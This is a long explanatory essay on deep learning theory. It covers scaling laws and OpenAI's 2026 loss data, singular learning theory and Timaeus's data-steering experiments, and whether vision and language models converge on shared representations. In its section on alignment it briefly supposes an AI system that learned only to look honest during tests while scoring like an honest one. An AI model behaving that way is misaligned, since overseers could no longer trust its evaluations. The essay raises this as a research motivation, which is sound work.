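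It is also unclear how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) solves a simplified case exactly. In that case, power laws in the statistics of the data carry over into the loss, and the loss levels off where the data's power law ends. If real networks behave the same way, a scaling law could fail at larger scales without any sign of this in smaller models.

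### Predicting an exponent before training

In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues went much further in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculating an exponent from the text itself. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text.

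The two fit together because a small training set has too few examples to reveal the faint correlations between distant tokens. With D tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√D. If the correlation at distance n falls as n^(−β), a network can detect it out to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)), and more data therefore let it use a longer context. If the avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) with the length of that context, then the avoidable part of the loss falls as

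D^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.5, the exponent would be 0.25, and ten times the data would remove 44% of the avoidable loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues compared their predictions with GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks that they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report a "remarkable match" and describe their theory as the first to predict such an exponent for a modern language model on natural text.

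This is much stronger evidence than a good fit would be, because the formula has no free parameters. A theorist can always choose a dimension or a distribution of skills that reproduces a known exponent, but here both numbers come from the text before anyone trains a network. A harder test would be to scramble a text so that it loses only its long-range correlations, predict the new exponent, and then train a network on the scrambled text.

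The result covers only the exponent for data, when the model is large enough not to be the bottleneck. Both collections are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that companies use. The theory also takes the statistics of language as given, while models of how sentences are built up in layers are meant to explain them. If the formula holds at much larger scale, and for computer code as well as prose, it would make a class of previously unpredictable facts predictable, as a breakthrough should. It extends several years of work by some of the same physicists, so it is arguable whether the accumulation of existing ideas could have produced it.

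### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Laboratories rarely share such records. The losses are log-perplexities on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of the announcement, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

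In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

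Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year under a power law, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last. To go down the same curve seven times as fast, a company that had been doubling its computation each year would have to multiply it by at least 128 each year.

No company could add chips at that rate, so OpenAI more likely moved to a different curve. A scaling law applies to one training recipe, meaning a particular architecture, mixture of data and training rule. The forecast for GPT-4 worked because OpenAI had trained the small models in the same way. A new recipe that needs half the computation lowers the loss as much as doubling the computation would, but the old curve can't be used to predict when someone will invent it. Even small trials of the new recipe may not show how much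 it will help in a large run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a very large one.

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, where Raschka would have preferred training computation. Plotting computation would help outsiders tell how much of the drop came from using more of it and how much from a change in the scaling curve itself.

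The acceleration may just be OpenAI catching up after a stall. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anthropic's loss kept falling over that period, and Techkoll reports that its fall sped up less clearly in 2026, which also fits a catch-up by OpenAI. But with less than a year of data after the break, nobody can rule out a lasting acceleration.

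Part of the break could also come from the measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this change. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the loss per token would go up even if the model were no worse. This would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper.

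### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on how far they advance until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

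*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the argument. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

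The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Pachocki thinks later training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much of models' improvement is separate from lower loss. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best models' capability rose overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Capability therefore seems to depend heavily on both loss and factors that loss doesn't capture, although Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate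 applies to the strongest private models.

The breaks in loss and capabilities also came at different times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that on most of its measures capabilities began improving faster around the time that reasoning models arrived, along with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When the loss started falling quickly in 2026, according to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reach an answer, and that OpenAI has shifted its effort between this skill and prediction over time. Nobody has tested this properly.

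Averaging the loss over all tokens may account for some of the gap. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a piece of code works, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1000, or 0.0022, a tenth of the reduction OpenAI used to achieve in a year. Most of the other 999 tokens are brackets, common words and names that appeared a line earlier, and a model can get better at predicting those without becoming noticeably more useful.

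Research from 2025 found that loss tracks test scores well if the training data stay fixed, and Raschka is struck by how well loss still matches his impression of real-world performance. People can measure this correlation after the fact, but Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. A scaling law can help OpenAI estimate the cost of reaching 0.70 with its present recipe, but nobody has a formula for what a model at that loss will be able to do.

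## Singular learning theory and the geometry of solutions

Two networks with the same loss can work differently inside, which is one reason loss is a poor guide to behaviour. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000, adds a second number, the learning coefficient λ, which measures a solution's complexity by how much its weights can vary without making the predictions worse. Timaeus, a research organisation announced in October 2023, set out to use this mathematics to make "fundamental breakthroughs" in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

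### Many weights, one function

A model with two weights, y = abx, fits data that follow y = 2x perfectly when a = 1 and b = 2, or when a and b are any other pair whose product is 2. On a graph of a against b, these solutions form a curve, and the loss is lowest at every point along it. More data will give a more precise estimate of the product ab but will never determine the individual values of a and b.

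Standard statistics assumes a single best setting of the weights, with the loss rising around it in every direction like a bowl. Many of its formulas require inverting the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination of weights. For the model y = abx, that matrix is proportional to one with b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off the diagonal. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is always zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formulas fail. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if every weight setting gives a different function and the matrix is always invertible, and singular otherwise.

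Neural networks are singular for several reasons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value. This freedom varies between solutions, because a network that needs only a few of its neurons leaves many weights free. The set of solutions can also intersect itself. In the model y = abx, if the data follow y = 0, either a or b must be zero and the other can take any value, so the solutions form a cross. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that such shapes may occur in real networks.

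Watanabe's coefficient λ measures how freely the weights can vary near a solution while the loss stays close to its minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a small λ means that many good settings remain.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Area left when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² (a bowl) | 1 | 1% |
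| (ab − 2)² (a valley) | 1/2 | 10% |
| a²b⁴ (a flatter cross) | 1/4 | 32% |

λ is always d/2 in a regular model with d weights, but it can be far smaller in a singular model, where it depends on the data as well as the network.

### Free energy and phase changes

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't adjust a single set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability and updates them all as data arrive. After n examples, a setting with loss L per example has had its probability multiplied by e^(−nL), apart from a factor that all settings share. Most of the probability around a solution comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

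F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Free energy has an error term that grows with n, the number of training examples, and a complexity term that grows with ln n. Because n grows faster than ln n, accuracy counts for more relative to simplicity as data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with L = 0.09 and λ = 20.

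| Examples | F for A | F for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 228 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,084 |
| 14,400 | 1,488 | 1,487 |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,998 |

A is more probable until n reaches about 14,400, and B is more probable after that. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favor of A to 100 to 1 in favor of B within about 1,000 examples, although neither solution has changed. Smaller terms that the formula omits can shift the crossing point.

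If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner assigns more posterior probability to the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ. Compression bounds assume a preference for simple solutions, and this result explains that preference for Bayesian learners.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network, including deep linear ones. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still gives only upper limits on λ.

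For anything larger, researchers estimate λ by disturbing the network. In the method of Lau and colleagues, a program starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step goes downhill, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back a little towards the start. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

With 50,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.05 would give a λ of about 230. If the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, the noise has little effect and the estimate is low.

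The estimates closely matched the exact values on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues then applied the method to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples gave a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss had mostly reached zero and no longer distinguished the runs. Nobody knows the true λ of such a network, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing similar networks.

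### Watching structure form

Developmental interpretability tries to understand a network by following how its structure forms during training. The idea has support outside Timaeus. Naomi Saphra, then a research fellow at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a boundary wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model between the boundaries.

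| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns to predict from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token, and λ falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated text. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" comes up again, it raises the probability of "cat".

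The team also trained a transformer with 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The average loss would not reveal this drop in robustness, but λ fell substantially over the same period. More familiar measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear stages in training.

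Researchers already knew about induction heads, so finding them again mainly shows that λ responds to real changes. Later work found structures nobody was looking for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, researchers calculated a separate λ for each attention head and discovered a group of heads that memorise common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. Heads with a higher λ tended to memorise more, while those with a lower λ tended to follow simple procedures such as induction. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found a structure related to counting spaces. According to the survey, calculating λ for each head takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

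### Steering training through the data

Timaeus's larger aim is to trace how particular training data produce particular structures. Its main tool is the susceptibility, a term from physics, where one can predict how a magnet will respond to a weak field from the way it fluctuates without one. The researchers generate many noisy copies of a trained network, as they do to estimate λ, and choose a quantity φ that says something about its structure. If the copies that predict a certain example well also tend to have a high φ, then giving that example more weight in training should raise φ. In symbols,

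susceptibility = −Cov(φ, loss on the example − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance across the noisy copies. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculated 780,000 sets of these numbers, one set for each token in its context, for a language model with 14 million weights. They fell into groups that matched hundreds of patterns in the text, such as the starts of sentences and pieces of code.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose a change in φ and solve for the smallest change in the training data that should produce it. In one test, they varied how much the tokens most closely tied to induction counted in training, and retrained the 3-million-parameter language model four times at each setting. Giving those tokens almost no weight prevented induction heads from forming, and counting them two or four times made the heads form sooner. The method had identified the tokens from its own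 measurements, though anyone who knows what induction heads do might have predicted the result.

In a second, more telling test, small transformers had to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Like the hundred copies of BERT, networks with the same training score differed sharply on the omitted strings. On average, 100 networks trained on the original data rejected these strings 31% of the time, and most had learned to count.

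Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise λ for each solution. They added strings that were almost correctly nested, which, according to the theory, would make the nesting solution more complex. All 100 new networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. A different addition, meant to make counting more complex, raised accuracy to about 50%, but it did so by lowering λ for both solutions, especially nesting. The solution whose λ fell relative to the other's still became more common, as the theory predicts, but the method for choosing the data had partly failed.

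This is the best evidence that the theory can reveal something new about behaviour. Both solutions classify all the added strings identically, so ordinary training scores give no reason to expect that adding them would favour one solution over the other.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, moved to a model with 9 billion weights. It was a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give the kind people prefer. Reward models often favour long, heavily formatted answers over correct ones. The researchers recalculated the weight of each training example to reduce this bias, then trained the model again. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

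| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Better style on the correct answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style on both answers | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Better style on the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average of the three | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| A separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between the first and third rows shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it did not become a better judge overall. A rival method that adjusts a finished reward model, without retraining or this theory, gained up to 13.2 points on the hardest cases with a different model, close to the 14.2 here. Wang and colleagues could also reuse their weights for versions of the model with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that they had found something about the data and not just about one network.

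### Whether the theory describes gradient descent

Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ even in the model y = abx. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability along the valley where ab = 2. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² fixed, as it does in deep linear networks, so its starting point determines where in the valley it stops. This difference is harmless here because every point in the valley computes the same function. In a large network, gradient descent might reach a solution with very little Bayesian probability just because that solution was on its path downhill. Also, the n in the free energy formula counts examples, not training steps, so the formula can't give the step at which a network will change.

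Timaeus's researchers acknowledge this gap. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, and Hoogland and colleagues describe their use of the theory as an analogy. One response, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to treat the weights around each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model. This makes λ a reasonable description of the network at that point, but doesn't explain how training got it there. Some evidence connects the two kinds of learning. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with very small networks in which both kinds went through sudden changes that showed up in λ, and the parentheses experiment worked under ordinary training. However, the theory's usual phase change raises λ, while λ fell during some stages of training in both of Hoogland and colleagues'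 transformers. They say a full explanation is an open problem.

The estimates are also uncertain. In early 2024, Timaeus listed among its main doubts whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale. By the end of that year, it reported that work on models with billions of weights had removed its main concerns. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), an independent team at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since reopened the question in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied a language model with a billion weights as it learned to match brackets. Under standard settings, the noisy steps moved each weight by several times its normal size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the original solution. When the team pulled the weights back hard enough to prevent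 this, the estimate depended almost entirely on the pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore built a more careful measurement and compared it with the effect of switching off each of the model's 144 components. In the final model, components with a higher λ tended to matter more for brackets in artificial strings, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text it was only 0.16, though the team had not identified which components handle those. Across 154 saved stages of training, changes in the curvature around a component correlated with changes in its importance (0.51). But a component's curvature correlated almost as well with the average trend of the whole model (0.50), which makes it hard to use curvature to tell when a particular component is forming.

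Ji and colleagues also found that ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate as long as the model's predictions stayed the same, with a remainder of typically about 0.03%. Flat directions still matter, but researchers can count them without Watanabe's more advanced mathematics. This seems to conflict with the results from the small regression transformer, where λ showed stages that the usual measures of curvature missed. The looser estimates may have picked up something real farther from the trained weights, or they may have been partly an artefact of the sampling. Neither possibility is settled, because Ji and colleagues tested only one model on one artificial task.

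*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a different objection, that the evidence for λ as a detector of new abilities is "largely retrospective". Researchers have saved copies of a model during training, then matched changes in λ to events they could identify by other means after training ended. Nobody has used λ to predict a change. This objection applies less to the work on steering, where researchers changed the data first and then trained new networks. Some sudden changes also may not be phase changes in Watanabe's sense. The survey describes experiments in which many heads developed induction gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp jump.

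### The argument for alignment

Developers control what an AI system does mostly by choosing its training data and the answers they reward. Timaeus argues that this control is fragile because different internal algorithms can do equally well in training and then behave differently elsewhere, as the parentheses networks did. A system that had learned to be honest might score the same as one that had learned to look honest during tests. Timaeus therefore argues that alignment requires a theory of how data select one internal structure over another, and that singular learning theory is the best candidate because it connects the data, the geometry of the loss and the structure in one mathematical framework. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) likewise asks which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

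The argument has attracted substantial funding. In 2026 Timaeus's researchers joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to form Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. In its founding statement, Resolution argues that a very complete theory of deep learning would make certain alignment problems trivial, because developers could use the data and the training process to rule out some outcomes, but it does not expect to get such a theory. It plans to combine singular learning theory with several other approaches, and concedes that singular learning theory "might give us the knobs" but not instructions for setting them.

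The first half of the argument is strong, and the parentheses networks are a clear example of it. The claim that this particular theory will fill the gap is much less certain. Steering also requires a known target. Wang and Murfet could measure both solutions because they already had networks that had learned each one. For the reward model, a benchmark separated style from correctness. Nobody has a pair of advanced AI systems to measure in the same way, one known to be honest and the other known to only seem honest.

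## Looking for the explanation in the data

Researchers at Timaeus changed which solution a network learned by changing its training data. Some people think the missing theory will come from studying the data. In their view, theorists already know a fair amount about networks and training rules, but they lack an account of the structure in photographs and text that makes learning possible.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem requires

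Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule for eight possible inputs and has seen the correct answers for five. The other three inputs have eight possible combinations of answers. Whatever the program predicts, it gets all three right under one combination, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under the last. Averaged over the eight combinations, it gets 1.5 out of three right, the same as the average from tossing a coin.

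David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalizes this. All learning methods do equally well on examples they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible rule. A method that beats chance on photographs must therefore do worse than chance on some other data.

Real data are far from arbitrary, and Simon and colleagues list regularities that many datasets share. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Images and sounds have structure at many scales, and theorists often model images and text as small parts that combine into larger ones. Simon and colleagues also report that two very different designs, convolutional networks and transformers, recognise images about equally well given the same data, computation and training recipe. This suggests the choice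 between them explains little of their success.

A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* uses the theorem to argue for a theory of data. The theory of learning is now sophisticated but still explains little about the strongest language models, and the commenter takes this as a sign that theorists are looking in the wrong place. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions.

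The reviewer replies that the theorem equally requires a suitable inductive bias, because a rock can't learn anything from any amount of data. The reviewer also asks why a theory of data should be useful if theories of learning haven't been, and why an adequate explanation must exist. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both a theory of the data and a theory of how a network learns from it.

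The reviewer is right about the theorem. It requires the method to match the data but doesn't establish which of the two is harder to explain. The similar results of different architectures don't establish this either, because the architectures may do equally well due to a shared bias. Simon and colleagues interpret some of the evidence this way.

### Different networks, the same images

Some of that evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained models with different architectures and training methods on the same photographs. Starting from the same noise and using a procedure that adds no further randomness, the models produced nearly identical images.

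With few training images and a large network, the reason is simple. The best possible guess at the original behind a noisy image x is an average of the training images, in which image yᵢ has a weight proportional to

e^(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise. A large network learns this formula almost exactly, so it can only reproduce its training images, and every such network reproduces the same ones. With much more data the networks can no longer memorise everything, and they generate new images. Yet they still agree with one another.

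Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the networks have all learned the true distribution behind the photographs, which would favour the data as the explanation. But the formula gives the lowest possible training loss for a dataset of any size, so a network that generates new images has not reached that minimum, and different networks must fall short of it in much the same way. This looks like a shared inductive bias. Simon and colleagues cite work that assumes such a bias, including a preference for using nearby pixels, and accurately predicts how diffusion models behave.

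The training objective matters too. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, rarely produce matching images from the same noise, even when they train on the same photographs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks have not captured the distribution well. But the networks' objective only requires the whole collection of outputs to look realistic. It doesn't specify which noise should become which image, so two networks that captured the distribution perfectly could still produce different images from the same noise.

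### Whether language and vision models converge

Diffusion models trained on the same photographs already have a lot in common, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared models that learn from text with models that learn from images. They reported that the two kinds of model measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea that visible things are shadows of ideal forms.

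Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. They found that the overlap was larger for better language models. In a later replication with one pair of models, about 1.35 out of ten matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance.

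Such comparisons can make large models look more alike than they are, for two reasons. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both by shuffling the items so that images and captions no longer matched, and measuring how much similarity remained.

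Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and a global score, which compares the whole arrangement of items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap in nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

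Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap in the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, a model may pick a poor match because nothing better is available. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Among recent language models, the overlap also no longer rose with ability.

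Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. The ten nearest items make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, but only one in every 1.5 million items in the largest collection, so the test is much stricter there. When the neighbourhood is kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap hardly changes as the collection grows. The stricter test doesn't explain the whole drop, because Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same kind kept agreeing under it.

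Shi and colleagues also question the correction for lucky matches. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and global similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. The correction did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match. They consider global convergence an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree on relations between items at large scales as well as small ones. Its large-scale measure uses the shortest set of links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the small-scale one.

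Models that learn from images and from text therefore seem to share broad categories. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so the shared categories may partly reflect what people find worth recording. A similarity score can't show why the models arrange things as they do. Explaining that would require predicting the arrangement from the data.

### Predicting a representation from a hidden process

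Computational mechanics makes such a prediction possible for simple data. Physicists developed this theory to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to calculate a shape, then looked for that shape inside a trained transformer.

The data came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states nobody can see and produces a visible letter at each step. This one had three states. At each step it stayed in the same state with probability 90% or moved to each of the others with probability 5%, then produced a letter. State 1 produced A with probability 85%, and B and C with probability 7.5% each. State 2 produced mostly B and state 3 mostly C, with the same probabilities.

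An ideal observer who knows these rules still has to work out the current state from the letters. The observer keeps a probability for each state, called a belief state, and updates it with each letter x by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j ∝ P(x | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(i → j)

The sum accounts for possible moves between states, and the factor in front accounts for the letter.

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
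|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Every letter moves the point towards a corner by an amount that depends on where the point was. Plotting the beliefs for all possible strings gives a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

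Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the states. At each position, the transformer stores 64 numbers in its residual stream, the running record that its layers read and add to. The researchers used linear regression to find the combination of those numbers that best matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and a plot of the result showed the fractal.

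A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. Fitting the regression on 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned beliefs to strings, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and emerged gradually.

For this process, the beliefs can be worked out from the probabilities of the next letter, so the transformer might have represented only those probabilities. A second process, in which the beliefs can't always be worked out this way, repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Its observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances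 between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This means the transformer had also kept information that was useful only for predicting later bits.

For processes like these, the theory does what a breakthrough should, predicting a detailed structure inside a network that nobody would have guessed from the letters. However, finding beliefs in a network doesn't show that the network uses them, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether it does. The data also don't require the network to represent beliefs linearly, since another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. Explaining why gradient descent finds the linear version requires a theory of training.

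### From toy processes to language

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time. Some of the processes they trained the networks on would need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. The networks learned the compact description. This doesn't require quantum physics in the computer, because the mathematics only needs lists of real numbers, which networks already use. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could approximate belief updates.

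Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables, such as the topic, the tone and who is speaking. Tracking every combination of them quickly becomes impossible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, with three dimensions each, into a single stream of tokens. A belief about all the combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, compared with the 135 that the combined belief would have needed.

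The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the five beliefs depend on one another, so keeping them separate now made predictions worse. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps and expanded only later in training. An ideal observer would have no reason to do this, so the networks' own bias must have contributed.

Evidence from natural language is much weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes. Such a shape can arise by accident, so Levinson tested whether a position within it predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed on at least one kind of sample, while none of the 3 randomly assembled groups did. This comparison is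 weak, because even if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would fail nearly a quarter of the time. Levinson also moved the model's activity between the corners of each shape. Only one of the five groups that passed changed the model's writing more than the random groups did, and it seemed to track whether a text uses the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the results "preliminary evidence".

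The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true hidden variables of English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around this by adding a known one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a program nudged the model's internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the program had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, with 110 million weights, on the text alone.

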